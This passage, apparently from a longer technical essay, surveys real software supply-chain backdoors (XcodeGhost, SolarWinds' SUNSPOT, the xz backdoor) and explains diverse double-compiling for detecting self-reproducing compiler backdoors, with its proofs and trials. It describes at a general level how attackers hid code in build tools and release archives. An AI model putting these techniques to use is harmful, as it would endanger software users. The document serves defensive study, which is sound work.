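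XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, also added code to programs through their libraries. Xcode is Apple's software for developing iPhone and Mac apps. Its installer was nearly 3 gigabytes, and downloads from Apple could be very slow in China, so some developers there got it elsewhere. About six months before the discovery, somebody had posted links on Chinese developer forums to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 were all infected.

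The attacker had added a file of malicious machine code to Xcode. A few days later, a follow-up from Palo Alto Networks, *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, explained that the attacker had also changed a settings file so that the linker put this code into every app. Developers could have noticed the extra files by checking Xcode's digital signature, and the linker's new instruction by reading the build logs.

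Chinese developers made the malware public on the social network Weibo, and researchers at Alibaba analysed and named it. Early counts of infected apps ranged from 39 to 3,418. Apple's figures came out years later in its court case against Epic Games. According to internal emails quoted in VICE's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps. WeChat was one of the affected apps. The malware mostly collected general information, such as the device's name and language, and Apple said it knew of no malicious use.

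XcodeGhost couldn't reproduce itself. Infected apps ran on phones and had no effect on any copy of Xcode, so it reached new developers only when they downloaded the bad installer or got it from a colleague. Apple told developers to recompile their apps with the official Xcode and resubmit them. Recompiling would not have been enough if the official Xcode had come from an infected toolchain, but there is no sign that it had.

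At a conference in 2012, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had already proposed attacking apps through Xcode, according to a leaked document that The Intercept reported on in March 2015. The infected installers began to circulate that same month. Palo Alto Networks pointed out the coincidence, but it is weak evidence of a connection. Other attackers later used a similar trick on Windows in Operation ShadowHammer, which Kaspersky disclosed in 2019. According to Wheeler, they targeted at least three games companies and changed one line in the companies' development software so that it used a tampered library instead of one of Microsoft's.

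### Tampered source: SolarWinds and xz

The attackers behind the SolarWinds and xz incidents tampered with the input to the development tools, not the tools themselves. At SolarWinds, intruders installed a program called SUNSPOT on a server where the company built Orion, its product for managing computer networks. CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that investigated the attack, describes the program in *SUNSPOT*. Every second, the program checked whether Microsoft's build tool was running. If the tool was building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original when the build finished.

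The intruders took care to avoid build errors, which would have led SolarWinds's developers to investigate. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if its hash matched that of the version the intruders had prepared for, and the added code switched off compiler warnings about itself. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that an October 2019 update carried the intruders' test code to customers, and that by February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the infected updates and distributed them as usual.

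CNCF's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* lists governments and finance, technology and telecommunications companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia among those affected. The attackers seem to have been interested enough in only a few hundred customers to send them further malware, according to SecurityWeek. The attack became public in December 2020. The security company FireEye published a report on the backdoor, and investigators found SUNSPOT on the build server.

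SUNSPOT stayed on the server because a scheduled task restarted it after each reboot. It was not part of the toolchain and never copied itself into anything, so if SolarWinds had built Orion from the same source on a clean machine, the result would have been clean. A reproducible build would have exposed the difference, and Wheeler recommends that check against such attacks.

Xz is a widely used compression program with a library, liblzma, that many other programs load. The attacker, who used the name "Jia Tan", spent more than two years preparing. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to hand over control, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

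The backdoor arrived in February 2024 in two parts. Jia Tan put the machine code in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing. Nobody was likely to read those, because the project had said for years that many of its test files were made by hand and had no better source code than the files themselves. The script that started adding this code to the library was only in the release archives, the packaged source that most distributions build from. It acted only in builds of Debian or RPM packages for x86-64 Linux that used GCC and the GNU linker.

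On some distributions, sshd, the program that handles remote logins, loads liblzma indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor would let the attacker run commands without logging in. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported noticing slow logins and odd errors from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In his example, a rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Jia Tan had already released a second version to remove the valgrind errors, and had given a false account of how the changed test files were made.

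Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then the backdoor had reached Debian's unstable and testing versions and Fedora's Rawhide and version 40 beta, but hardly any stable releases. Debian stopped its builds and reinstalled its build machines from the stable version, in case the backdoor had affected them.

The xz backdoor couldn't reproduce itself through clean source. It targeted sshd, and there is no sign that it altered compilers or later copies of xz. Building xz from the public repository left out the script, so the code in the test files stayed inactive. Arch Linux switched to this method as soon as it learned of the problem. Reproducible builds would have been less useful here than at SolarWinds because the backdoor was already in the release archive, so two people who built that archive under the same conditions could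 both have got it.

Xz would still have been a useful starting point for a worse attack, because it is in the NixOS seed and unpacks the source of other programs. Shortly before the discovery, the original maintainer had also proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox said of that possibility, "We're not at trusting trust levels yet", but he thought it would have been one step closer.

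### Self-reproducing attacks outside the laboratory

Thompson's experiment on his colleagues at Bell Labs is still the only well-documented case of a compiler backdoor that reproduced itself from clean source on other people's computers. No comparable attack by a criminal or a government is publicly known.

Wheeler quotes one story of a malicious case, which the programmer Mike Stute told in answer to the question "What is a coder's worst nightmare?" Stute wrote that a former graduate student had tampered with a compiler so that it inserted subliminal messages into a program and a secret password into the login program. He said the compiler reinfected itself when his team rebuilt it from source. The story is plausible, but Wheeler gives no binary, second witness or other record to support it. Thompson described the same login backdoor in his lecture, so the student may have read the lecture,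 or the story may borrow from it.

Other malware has spread from developer to developer without meeting the three conditions. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* (2020) describes malware that infected projects in the NetBeans development environment and, like Induc, spread through the files developers built. GitHub found 26 infected open-source projects after a researcher alerted it. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 stole credentials from maintainers of packages on npm, a collection of JavaScript software, and used them to publish infected versions of the maintainers' other packages. Malka and colleagues point out that anyone could read the worm's code in the published packages, and that rebuilding from the original source removed it.

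Researchers have built several working trusting-trust attacks. Besides the attack on strip and Cox's modified Go compiler, Manish Goregaokar demonstrated one in the Rust compiler, and Yrjan Skrimstad built another for Go in a thesis at the University of Oslo. Skrimstad cites Induc and XcodeGhost as proof that attacks through compilers are a real threat. Those incidents show that attackers will tamper with development tools and can reach millions of people that way, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used a self-reproducing compiler in a real attack.

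Attackers may not have needed a trusting-trust attack. The people behind XcodeGhost, SUNSPOT and xz all got their code into software that others trusted, without having to make it survive a rebuild of the toolchain. The SolarWinds intruders were skilled and patient and had access to a build server, yet they chose to swap a source file. This fits Cox's view that easier options usually exist.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because people found most of these attacks through side effects or carelessness. Thompson's compiler grew each time it was rebuilt, and the xz backdoor slowed logins. Induc had no such symptoms and lasted for months on a great many computers, even though it left a changed library and a backup of the original in Delphi's folders. A self-reproducing backdoor that stayed dormant outside a few chosen targets would be much harder to notice. Such attacks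 are probably rare, but a careful one could have gone unnoticed because hardly anyone runs the kind of test that would find it.

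## Diverse double-compiling step by step

A victim of the tampered compiler B needs a second compiler to detect the attack. Two untampered compilers almost always produce different bytes from the same source, so comparing the second compiler's output directly with the suspect binary would not show whether the binary had been tampered with. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) therefore adds a second round of compilation, after which the result should match an untampered compiler's binary bit for bit.

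### Earlier suggestions

In 1984, soon after Thompson's lecture, Steve Draper recommended compiling with either a different compiler or a "paraphrase" of the suspect one, perhaps with a few dummy statements added. A first compilation would remove the backdoor, and a second would produce a clean compiler. John McDermott added in 1988 that the other compiler could be a cut-down one, or one padded with code unrelated to compiling. Lawrence Lee in 2000 and Lukasz Luzar in 2003 described similar steps on mailing lists.

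According to Wheeler, none of them pointed out that the result could be identical to the original binary. Their methods would give users a clean compiler if the replacement was clean, but couldn't show whether someone had tampered with the old one. Everyone who wanted the benefit also had to rebuild the compiler before using it. With an exact comparison, an outsider can test a binary after its release, and everyone else can keep using it.

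Henry Spencer suggested this comparison in a few sentences on a mailing list in November 1998. His inspiration was an exercise for finding compiler bugs, from a 1970 book by William McKeeman and two colleagues. Several other people posted short descriptions of the idea in 2004. Spencer never pursued it and, according to Wheeler, eventually forgot about it.

Wheeler named the method and published the first detailed account in 2005, with an informal justification and a trial. That paper, like Spencer's message, covered only compilers that had compiled themselves. His 2009 dissertation extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler and added formal proofs.

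### The procedure

DDC needs two binaries and two sets of source code. (The letters P and T meant other things in the toy example.)

- A is the compiler binary under test.
- S is the source code that A is supposed to come from.
- P is the source code of A's parent, the compiler that is supposed to have built A.
- T is the binary of the second compiler.

P and S are often the same, because many developers compile a new version with itself before releasing it. If they differ, P may be an older version of S.

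The tester first repeats the build that supposedly produced A. If P = S, this means checking that A(S) = A. Wheeler compares this "regeneration check" to the control in an experiment. A tester who can't reproduce A with the original tools can't expect to reproduce it by a more complicated route. Passing the check doesn't show that A is clean, because B passes it too.

DDC itself then takes three steps:

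```
stage 1 = T(P)
stage 2 = (stage 1)(S)
compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit
```

A never runs during these steps, and a backdoor in A can alter only what A compiles, so such a backdoor can't influence stage 2.

The tester also needs a reliable comparison program and genuine copies of A, S and P. A tampered operating system could keep two versions of the compiler, run the bad one and show the clean one to anyone who reads the file. Wheeler therefore suggests shutting the suspect system down and reading A directly from its disk. The comparison covers the files' contents and anything else that affects how they run, which normally excludes modification dates.

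### Why stage 2 should match when stage 1 doesn't

As in GCC's build, stage 1 behaves the way its source, P, describes, but its bytes depend on T, the compiler that built it.

Wheeler illustrates this with two kinds of processor. Suppose P = S, S describes a compiler for Intel's x86 processors, and T produces code for the older Motorola 68000 family. Stage 1 runs only on a 68000 machine, so its bytes are nothing like those of A. But it still generates x86 code, because S describes an x86 compiler. When stage 1 compiles S, it should produce the same x86 code as A would, and an honest A compiles S into A. Stage 2 should therefore be identical to A, even though T generated the code of stage 1.

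This is the point that readers most often miss. Wheeler has complained that many of them still think DDC expects two different compilers to give the same output. (A misprint in the 2005 paper can't have helped, since one sentence requires stage 1 to be identical to A as well.)

The same reasoning explains why the first step uses P instead of S. When developers build version 2 of a compiler with version 1, the released binary, A, lacks version 2's new optimisations in its own code. If the tester compiled version 2's source in both steps, stage 2's code would have those optimisations and wouldn't match A, even if everyone had been honest.

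When P = S, the two compilations are the same as the first two stages of GCC's own build, with T as the starting compiler. GCC's check compares two binaries that descend from the same starting compiler, but DDC compares binaries with different ancestors. A compiler that passes GCC's check meets many of the conditions for DDC, such as giving the same output every time.

### Testing the toy compiler

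In the toy example, the honest binary C and the tampered binary B both reproduce themselves from the clean source S, so C(S) = C and B(S) = B. Suppose the tester has an honest second compiler, T, and P = S. Let D = T(S), which behaves like C but has different bytes.

If A is the honest compiler C, the test goes as follows:

1. T compiles S, so stage 1 is D.
2. D compiles S. Since D behaves like C, and C(S) = C, stage 2 is C.
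3. Stage 2 and A are both C, so they match.

If A is the tampered compiler B, the first two steps are the same, because neither involves A. Stage 2 is again C, which differs from B, so the comparison fails. B's trigger has no effect, because B never compiles S.

The outcome can change if somebody has tampered with T as well:

| A | T | Stage 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (honest) | honest | C | match |
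| B (tampered) | honest | C | mismatch |
| B (tampered) | has the same backdoor as B | B | match, and the test misses the attack |
| B (tampered) | has a similar backdoor with another password | a third binary | mismatch |
| C (honest) | has the same backdoor as B | B | mismatch, although A is clean |

The test misses the attack only when T's backdoor leads to the same bytes as A's, including the master password. A backdoor in T that affects S in any other way causes a mismatch. The tester may suspect the wrong compiler at first, but will know that the mismatch needs explaining.

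### Three machine-checked proofs

The toy example leaves open which conditions a real compiler has to meet. To pin them down, Wheeler wrote out the argument in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. He had expected to need one proof but found that he needed three. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, the slides for his thesis defence, gives their sizes:

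| Conclusion | Assumptions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| If stage 2 equals A, then A corresponds to S | 5 | 19 |
| Under benign conditions, stage 2 equals A | 9 | 30 |
| The binary of A's parent corresponds to P | 3 | 10 |

A binary corresponds to its source if it does exactly what the source specifies. A compiler translates a source accurately if it produces a binary that corresponds to that source.

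**A match implies correspondence.** Three of the five assumptions in the first proof are definitions: what stage 1 is, what stage 2 is, and how accurate translation relates to correspondence. The other two could be false for a particular compiler:

- T translates P accurately.
- P describes a compiler that, if accurately translated itself, translates S accurately.

T translates P accurately, so stage 1 is the compiler that P describes, and it translates S accurately. Stage 2 therefore corresponds to S. If A has the same bytes as stage 2, then A corresponds to S too.

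This argument doesn't depend on where A came from. Even if somebody had chosen A's bytes at random, a match would still mean that A corresponded to S. The converse doesn't hold, because a binary can correspond to S without matching. For example, somebody might have added unused data to the end of the file, or built A honestly with some other compiler.

**Honest compilers match.** The first proof would be useless if honest compilers never passed the test. The second shows that they must pass it under certain conditions. Let Q be the parent's binary, the one that supposedly compiled S to produce A. The proof keeps the three definitions and the assumption that T translates P accurately, and adds three conditions:

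- A really is the result of compiling S with Q.
- Q corresponds to P.
- P describes a compiler that is deterministic and portable when it compiles S.

The last two of the nine assumptions define "compile" and "deterministic and portable" in more detail. A program is deterministic and portable for a given input if it gives the same output every time, on every system used in the test or the original build. Wheeler's example is a C program that reads a number and adds one. It must print 6 when given 5, whichever compiler built it, but its output for 2,147,483,648 may vary because the C standard guarantees only that an ordinary integer can hold 16-bit values. P needs to meet this condition for only one input, S. It can use parallel tasks or random numbers as long as they don't affect the output when it compiles S.

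Stage 1 and Q both correspond to P, so they are two binaries of the same program. Given the same input, S, they must produce the same output. Stage 1 produces stage 2 and Q produces A, so stage 2 equals A.

P doesn't have to be bug-free for this to work. If a bug in P affects how S is compiled, stage 1 and Q both have that bug and produce the same error. Wheeler relaxed the requirements of this proof shortly before defending his dissertation in November 2009.

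**When the parent's binary is sound.** It is hard to check directly that Q corresponds to P, because this is the same problem that DDC is meant to solve for A. The third proof instead assumes that an older compiler, the grandparent, compiled P to produce Q and translated P accurately. By definition, Q then corresponds to P. If there was no grandparent, perhaps because somebody translated P into machine code by hand, the tester needs another reason to believe that Q corresponds to P.

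These conditions also show how a trusting-trust attack differs from a simple file swap. If an intruder replaces A with an unrelated malicious binary, A is no longer the result of compiling S with Q, and the regeneration check can reveal this. In the toy attack, A and Q are both B. Since B(S) = B, A is still the result of compiling S with Q, and the regeneration check passes. However, the condition that Q corresponds to P is false, and the tester needs T to expose this.

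Wheeler first wrote the proofs by hand, but they became hard to maintain once he allowed each compilation to run on a different system. He then tried PVS, a proof tool with a richer logic, but it took a lot of manual work. The final versions came from Prover9, a program that searches for proofs automatically by assuming that the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction. A separate program, Ivy, checked every step, and Ivy's checking method has been proved sound with another tool, ACL2.

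He also used a program called Mace4 to confirm that the assumptions of each proof are consistent, because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything. Mace4 found a small mathematical structure in which all the assumptions hold at once, so they can't contradict each other.

The tools leave little doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they can't establish that the assumptions are true of a particular compiler at a particular time. Two of the hardest assumptions to verify concern T and everything used to run it.

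### What the second compiler must and need not be

In DDC, T only has to translate P accurately, so it must support every language feature that P uses, in the way that P uses it. If P uses an unofficial extension of C, T must support that extension. If P relies on function arguments being evaluated in a particular order, T must evaluate them in that order. When P is written in two languages, as the Ada compiler GNAT is in Ada and C, T has to be a set of tools that handles both.

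T must also be free of any backdoor that would make stage 2 match a tampered A. Wheeler calls T "trusted" in the sense that the tester has "justified confidence" that it contains no triggers or payloads affecting the test. The word is a little misleading, because it suggests a compiler that one would trust with anything. The requirements are much weaker than that:

- T may be slow, and may produce slow code.
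- T may lack any language feature that P doesn't use.
- T may run on a different processor or operating system from A, as long as the tester can run stage 1.
- T may give different output each time, as long as every version of stage 1 is an accurate translation of P.
- T may have bugs that don't affect the compilation of P.
- T may even insert backdoors into other programs, as long as it leaves this compilation alone.

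If no existing compiler can handle P, the tester can extend one or write a simple one. The tester can also first convert the parts of P that an existing compiler can't handle, even by hand. This conversion counts as part of T, so it must be as trustworthy as the rest of T.

The tester must also be able to trust the system on which the compilations run. Take the attack that Malka and colleagues built around strip. If a tester examined only the compiler and used the same tampered strip on stage 2 as the developers had used on A, strip could add the same payload to both files, and they would match. To prevent this, the tester can run DDC on an unrelated system. Wheeler also recommends widening the definition of "compiler" where necessary, so that A includes the other tools and S includes their source. In principle, A could include everything that runs on the machine, even the operating system.

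A tester could gain confidence in T by proving it correct, but Wheeler thinks diversity takes much less work to achieve, and he describes several ways to get it. The most obvious is to choose a compiler that shares no code with A and has never been compiled by any version of A or its parent. Otherwise an old backdoor in A's family could have passed into T.

An old T also helps, because a compiler finished long before A's family existed is unlikely to contain a trigger for it. A newer T gives weaker evidence, because an attacker could have studied A before tampering with T. The tester has to confirm that an old compiler is really old, preferably by using the original disks or by comparing copies that different people have kept. Running T on a different processor and operating system guards against backdoors that work on only one kind of system.

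The tester can also change the text of P before T compiles it, by renaming variables or reordering statements where the order doesn't matter. A trigger that looks for particular lines may miss the altered version. But an attacker who expects such changes can write broader triggers, so it is better to use this method with an independent compiler than in place of one.

In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. This is an objection to relying on diversity, since two compilers might likewise make the same mistake on P and produce a false match. Wheeler accepts that ordinary bugs could cause this, but thinks it rare in mature compilers and irrelevant to deliberate attacks. He argues that a backdoor that recognises a compiler and copies itself into the next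 one takes skilful programming, and two teams won't write the same one by accident. This is convincing, but it doesn't rule out an attacker who has deliberately tampered with both compilers.

Using T only to check A is safer than replacing A with T. Somebody who switches to T depends on it completely, just as they used to depend on A. When T is only a check, an attacker has to tamper with both compilers in matching ways. The tester can choose T after the attacker has acted, and can keep the choice secret or repeat the test with other compilers. T may also be too slow or limited to replace A.

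### Reading a mismatch

If stage 2 differs from A, at least one of the second proof's assumptions is false. The comparison doesn't reveal which one, and most of the possibilities are innocent:

| Innocent cause | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| The tester used the wrong source, options, libraries or directory names | stage 1 and stage 2 are the compilations that the proof describes |
| The developers' records are wrong about how they built A | A is the result of compiling S with Q |
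| The compiler's output depends on the time, random numbers or leftover memory contents | P is deterministic and portable when it compiles S |
| T has a bug, or treats an extension differently | T translates P accurately |
| The compiler that built Q had a bug | Q corresponds to P |

The regeneration check helps narrow this down. If the tester can't reproduce A even with the original compiler, the likely causes are incomplete records or output that varies from run to run. Wheeler cites a report that an early Java compiler arranged some of its output according to where data happened to be in memory. Developers can usually fix such problems with the same methods they use for reproducible builds.

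If a later tool adds a date to the files, the tester can compare them before that tool runs. Ignoring differences that look harmless is risky, because it is very hard to show that they are harmless when an attacker may have designed them to look that way.

Repeating the test with another compiler, U, can help. If T and U both translate P accurately, and P meets the condition on determinism, they must lead to the same stage 2. If they don't, the fault is in T, U or P's portability. If the two stage 2 results match each other but not A, then A, its parent or the account of how they were built is suspect.

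The tester can then look at where the files differ. An extra date or file path is easy to recognise as harmless, but code that checks for a login program has no legitimate purpose in a compiler. Tracing a difference to its cause can take a long time in a large compiler. Until somebody has found the cause, a mismatch justifies further investigation but isn't evidence of an attack.

### Reading a match

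A match means that people can learn what A does by reading S, provided that the assumptions of the first proof hold. It doesn't mean that A is safe. If S itself contains a backdoor or an ordinary bug, an honest build of S contains it too, and DDC will report a match. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which in 2016 turned out to be adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. DDC wouldn't normally reveal a feature like that, because the compiler's own developers had put it there.

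Somebody therefore still has to read the source, and attackers can write code that misleads readers. In 2003 an unknown person tried to add two lines of code to the Linux kernel. The lines used `=`, which changes a value, where a reader would expect `==`, which only compares two values. The kernel's developers caught the change, but similar tricks can be hard to spot in a large program.

When P and S differ, reading S alone isn't enough. Suppose an attacker adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. The developers build version 3 with version 2, so the new binary contains the backdoor although its source is clean. A tester who uses version 2's source as P will build the same backdoor into stage 1, which then adds it to stage 2, and the files will match. The first proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that P describes a compiler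 that translates S accurately. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and warns that comparing only the first and last versions of the source will miss it.

A match also applies only to the files that the tester compared. Another binary with the same name and version number could still be malicious. Wheeler recommends publishing cryptographic hashes of the binary and the source with the result, so that users can check whether they have the same files. They don't have to repeat the test if they trust the organisation that ran it.

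The confidence a match deserves depends mostly on T. Wheeler says that unless someone has proved T and its environment correct, passing the test is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". A match is weak evidence if T is an old version of A on the same system, because one intruder could have tampered with both versions. Matches from several unrelated compilers on different systems are much stronger evidence, because the attacker would have had to plant a backdoor with the same effect in every one before the tests.

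## What diverse double-compiling has found, and where it fails

In 2004, a contributor to GCC's mailing list knew of nobody using a second compiler to look for trusting-trust attacks. Another replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler ran the first public trial a year later. His trials found bugs in compilers and build scripts. Neither his trials nor the later ones described here found a backdoor the testers didn't already know about.

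### The Tiny C Compiler

Wheeler wanted a small, fast, open-source compiler that was easy to build with another compiler. He chose the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), which Fabrice Bellard had developed from his winning entry in a 2002 contest for unreadable C programs. GCC 3.4.3 built tcc 0.9.20 on an x86 computer running Fedora Core 3 Linux, and tcc then built its own later versions up to 0.9.22. The last binary was A, the compiler under test, and GCC was T, the second compiler.

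Tcc consists of a compiler and a library of routines that the compiler copies into the programs it builds, so each stage took two compilations. The library's file format records the time of compilation, so Wheeler compared the object files inside the library rather than the library file itself. Compiler A passed the regeneration check, but stage 2 didn't match it.

After much effort, he traced the mismatch to two bugs in tcc. One affected how tcc writes numbers in machine code. Some x86 instructions can hold a number from −128 to 127 in one byte, but need four bytes for numbers outside that range. To choose between the short and long forms, tcc cuts the number down to one byte, expands it again and checks whether it has changed. The number −36 should come back unchanged, but when tcc compiled its own code for this check, it left out part of the expansion, so the resulting compiler got 220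 and chose the long form. GCC compiled the code correctly, so stage 1 chose the short form. The two compilers therefore produced instructions of different lengths that did the same thing.

The other bug involved a type of floating-point number that tcc stored in 12 bytes, although it set only 10 of them. The last two kept whatever was already in memory. When tcc stored a zero, the copy built by GCC left a 201 in the last byte, and the copy built by tcc left a 0. Programs don't use those two bytes, but the difference shows up in a bit-for-bit comparison.

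Neither bug was malicious, though the one involving numbers resembled an attack because tcc's binary didn't do what its source specified, each new copy had the same fault, and the regeneration check couldn't reveal it. Tcc's developers had already listed the bug in their notes, but Wheeler noticed the entry only after tracking down the bug himself.

Once he had worked around both bugs in the source, stage 2 and A matched exactly. He then treated the original version 0.9.22 as a later release of the corrected one. He read the few lines that differed, saw that they contained no backdoor, and built the original version with the compiler he had already checked.

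The match is weak evidence about tcc itself, because GCC had built the first tcc in the chain. A therefore descended from T, and a backdoor in GCC aimed at tcc could have affected both sides of the comparison. The trial is better evidence that the procedure works and detects very small differences.

### Compilers with a known backdoor

Daniel Menascé, a supervisor of Wheeler's dissertation, asked him to try DDC on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and the other with a self-reproducing backdoor. Goerigk had written them for ACL2, a theorem prover with its own dialect of Lisp. Wheeler converted them to Common Lisp, which has many more compilers, and used one of these, GNU CLISP, as T.

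Both of Goerigk's compilers correctly translated a factorial program, and both reproduced themselves from the correct compiler's source. They differed only when they compiled a particular login program. Stage 2 matched the correct compiler but not the malicious one. When Wheeler listed the differences between stage 2 and the malicious compiler, he could see code that checked whether the input was the login program, a check that a correct compiler does not need.

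This confirmed that DDC can detect the attack, although the conditions were easy. The compilers were tiny, their output was fairly readable, and Wheeler knew beforehand which was malicious.

Two student theses have since used DDC, in the strict sense, against backdoors that the students planted themselves. According to Wheeler's summaries, Yrjan Skrimstad's 2018 thesis starts from three different compilers to detect a backdoor in the Go compiler, and Niklas Rosencrantz's 2023 thesis at KTH in Stockholm applies DDC to a hypothetical theft of bitcoins.

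### GCC

In Wheeler's largest trial, he and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to check the GCC binaries that Fedora distributed, but they couldn't reproduce the binaries even with GCC. A developer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, tried to help. But the Fedora project hadn't recorded its builds in enough detail, and some builds had used software that wasn't in the distribution.

Wheeler therefore built his own GCC binary to test. He used Intel's C++ compiler, icc 11.0, which also compiles C, as T. Icc couldn't easily compile GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2, and the GCC that came with Fedora 9 couldn't compile version 3.1.1, so he settled on GCC 3.0.4. He tested only the C compiler, not the assembler, linker and other tools it relies on.

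Stage 2 again failed to match at first. GCC stores the full path of its build directory in the binary, so Wheeler had to use the same path each time. He also had to make a modern version of `tail`, a small Unix tool, accept an outdated command in the build script.

The last problem took longest to find, and Wheeler calls the search "extremely time-consuming". GCC's build script copied one library, libiberty, from stage 1 into stage 2 without recompiling it, although the documentation said that each stage recompiled the whole compiler. The finished GCC therefore contained code generated by two compilers.

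After he changed the script to rebuild libiberty, all seven of the compiler's files matched, including the 6,247,750-byte main program. He thought icc was independent of GCC for two reasons. Icc was proprietary, so Intel would have risked a serious copyright case by including much of GCC's code. An attacker would also have had to tamper with binaries at two unrelated organisations.

The trial showed that DDC works on a large compiler in industrial use. But it didn't verify a GCC binary that anyone else was using, since Wheeler had made A for the occasion and the attempt on Fedora's own binaries had failed. Fourteen years later, Monperrus (2023), in *diverse double-compilation*, a message to a mailing list on reproducible builds, was still asking whether anybody had a ready-made DDC of GCC for building packages. (Martin Monperrus later worked on the strip attack with Malka.)

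### Mes, OCaml and Rust

GNU Mes is a Scheme interpreter and C compiler that Guix uses early in its bootstrap. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) describes a test by developers from Guix, Nix and Debian at a meeting in Marrakesh. They built Mes on each distribution with a different major version of GCC, then used the result to build Mes again. The three final binaries were identical. A later build that started from tcc produced the same binary.

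These are the two compilations of DDC, and *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (Cascadian, 2020) quotes Wheeler as counting the test as a real case. The one difference from the standard procedure is that the developers compared several new binaries with each other instead of checking one already in use. The evidence is limited because the three original builds all began with GCC and shared much other software, including the Linux kernel and the C library. Cascadian agreed that future tests needed more varied compilers and operating systems. The developers spoke of "early steps" and planned to add Clang and Microsoft's C compiler.

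The test of OCaml, whose compiler is written in OCaml, came closer to the ideal. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022), in *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, checked the binaries that came with version 4.07 of the compiler and that everyone used to build it. OCaml had no suitable independent compiler, so they wrote one, called Camlboot, in two parts. `interp` is an interpreter, which runs OCaml programs directly from their source, and is written in about 3,000 lines of a small subset of OCaml. `minicomp` compiles that subset and is written in about 3,300 lines of Scheme.

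The process works like this:

1. `minicomp` compiles `interp` to bytecode, a set of simple instructions that a small C program carries out.
2. `interp` runs the source of OCaml's standard native compiler, which turns OCaml into machine code, and uses it to compile a faster copy of `interp`.
3. The faster copy runs the native compiler's source again, this time to compile OCaml's bytecode compiler. This gives stage 1.
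4. Stage 1 compiles the bytecode compiler's source once more. This gives stage 2, which the testers compare with the binary that came with OCaml.

The files matched bit for bit. The lexer generator, which writes the code that splits source text into words and symbols, also came as a binary and also passed. To build it, Courant and colleagues wrote a lexer by hand, because the generator's own source needs a lexer that the generator produces.

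In one comparison, a compiler run this way was 27,500 times slower than the normal native compiler. The first complete run took more than 30 hours, but the faster copy of `interp` and parallel compilation cut this to just under four. The final version of Camlboot took about two person-months to write, not counting earlier designs that the team discarded.

This was DDC in the strict sense, applied to a released binary using a second compiler written for the purpose. Courant and colleagues say the result proves that the binary contains no trusting-trust attack. That holds only if neither GCC nor Guile, the Scheme system that ran `minicomp`, had a backdoor with the same effect, since both were binaries that the test didn't check. Such a backdoor is hard to imagine, because it would have had to recognise a compiler that didn't exist until the test and turn its output into an exact copy of the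 suspect binary.

Other language developers had also told Courant and colleagues about two accidental bugs that survived from one compiler binary to the next. One was in a small Scheme system and the other was in an early version of Caml, OCaml's predecessor. DDC can catch bugs like these too, as the tcc trial showed.

Rust has a second compiler, mrustc, which John Hodge began writing in C++ in 2016. According to Courant and colleagues, mrustc can build version 1.39.0 of the standard compiler, rustc. That version can build 1.40, and so on up to 1.56, the current version when they wrote. Each step takes about three hours, so they estimated that the whole chain would take one or two days.

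Such a build gives users a Rust compiler that doesn't descend from an earlier Rust binary, but it isn't DDC on its own. To use mrustc as the independent starting point for DDC, a tester also has to match the source and settings that the developers used for a released rustc binary, then compare the result with that binary.

### A tampered tool on both sides

The attack on NixOS through strip exposes a weakness in how people have usually run these tests. Malka and colleagues object that DDC varies the compiler but not the tools that run after it, so a tampered strip used in both builds "cancels out" in the comparison.

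Suppose the developers run the tampered strip, R, on the honest compiler, C, and release the result, A = R(C). An honest second compiler produces C as stage 2. If the tester then runs R on stage 2 to prepare it for the comparison, the result is also R(C), so the files match.

Wheeler's trials were vulnerable to this. In the GCC trial, the same assembler and linker could have altered the binary under test and stage 2 in the same way. He acknowledged this at the time but chose to treat those tools as trustworthy, because he mainly wanted to know whether DDC would work on a compiler as big as GCC.

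His 2009 dissertation already answers the objection by counting strip and the other build tools as part of the "compiler", to be replaced along with it. The tester would have to compile strip's source with T, on a system that had never used the suspect seed, and run the new strip on stage 2. The result would be a clean stripped compiler, which wouldn't match A. Using another maker's strip would be less reliable, since two clean versions may arrange a file differently.

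Wheeler's proof assumes that T and everything used with it translate P accurately. A tampered strip makes that assumption false, so the objection doesn't refute the proof. It does show that a match for the compiler alone leaves the other build tools unchecked. For GCC, Wheeler wrote that covering them was "merely a matter of additional effort", but that effort could be large, because each added tool needs available source code, repeatable output and a second compiler that can build it. The C compiler alone was already difficult.

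Running the test on an unrelated system takes less work, and the Mes test partly did this. Guix, Nix and Debian each used their own tools, so if a tool in only one of them had added a payload to Mes, that system's binary would have differed from the other two.

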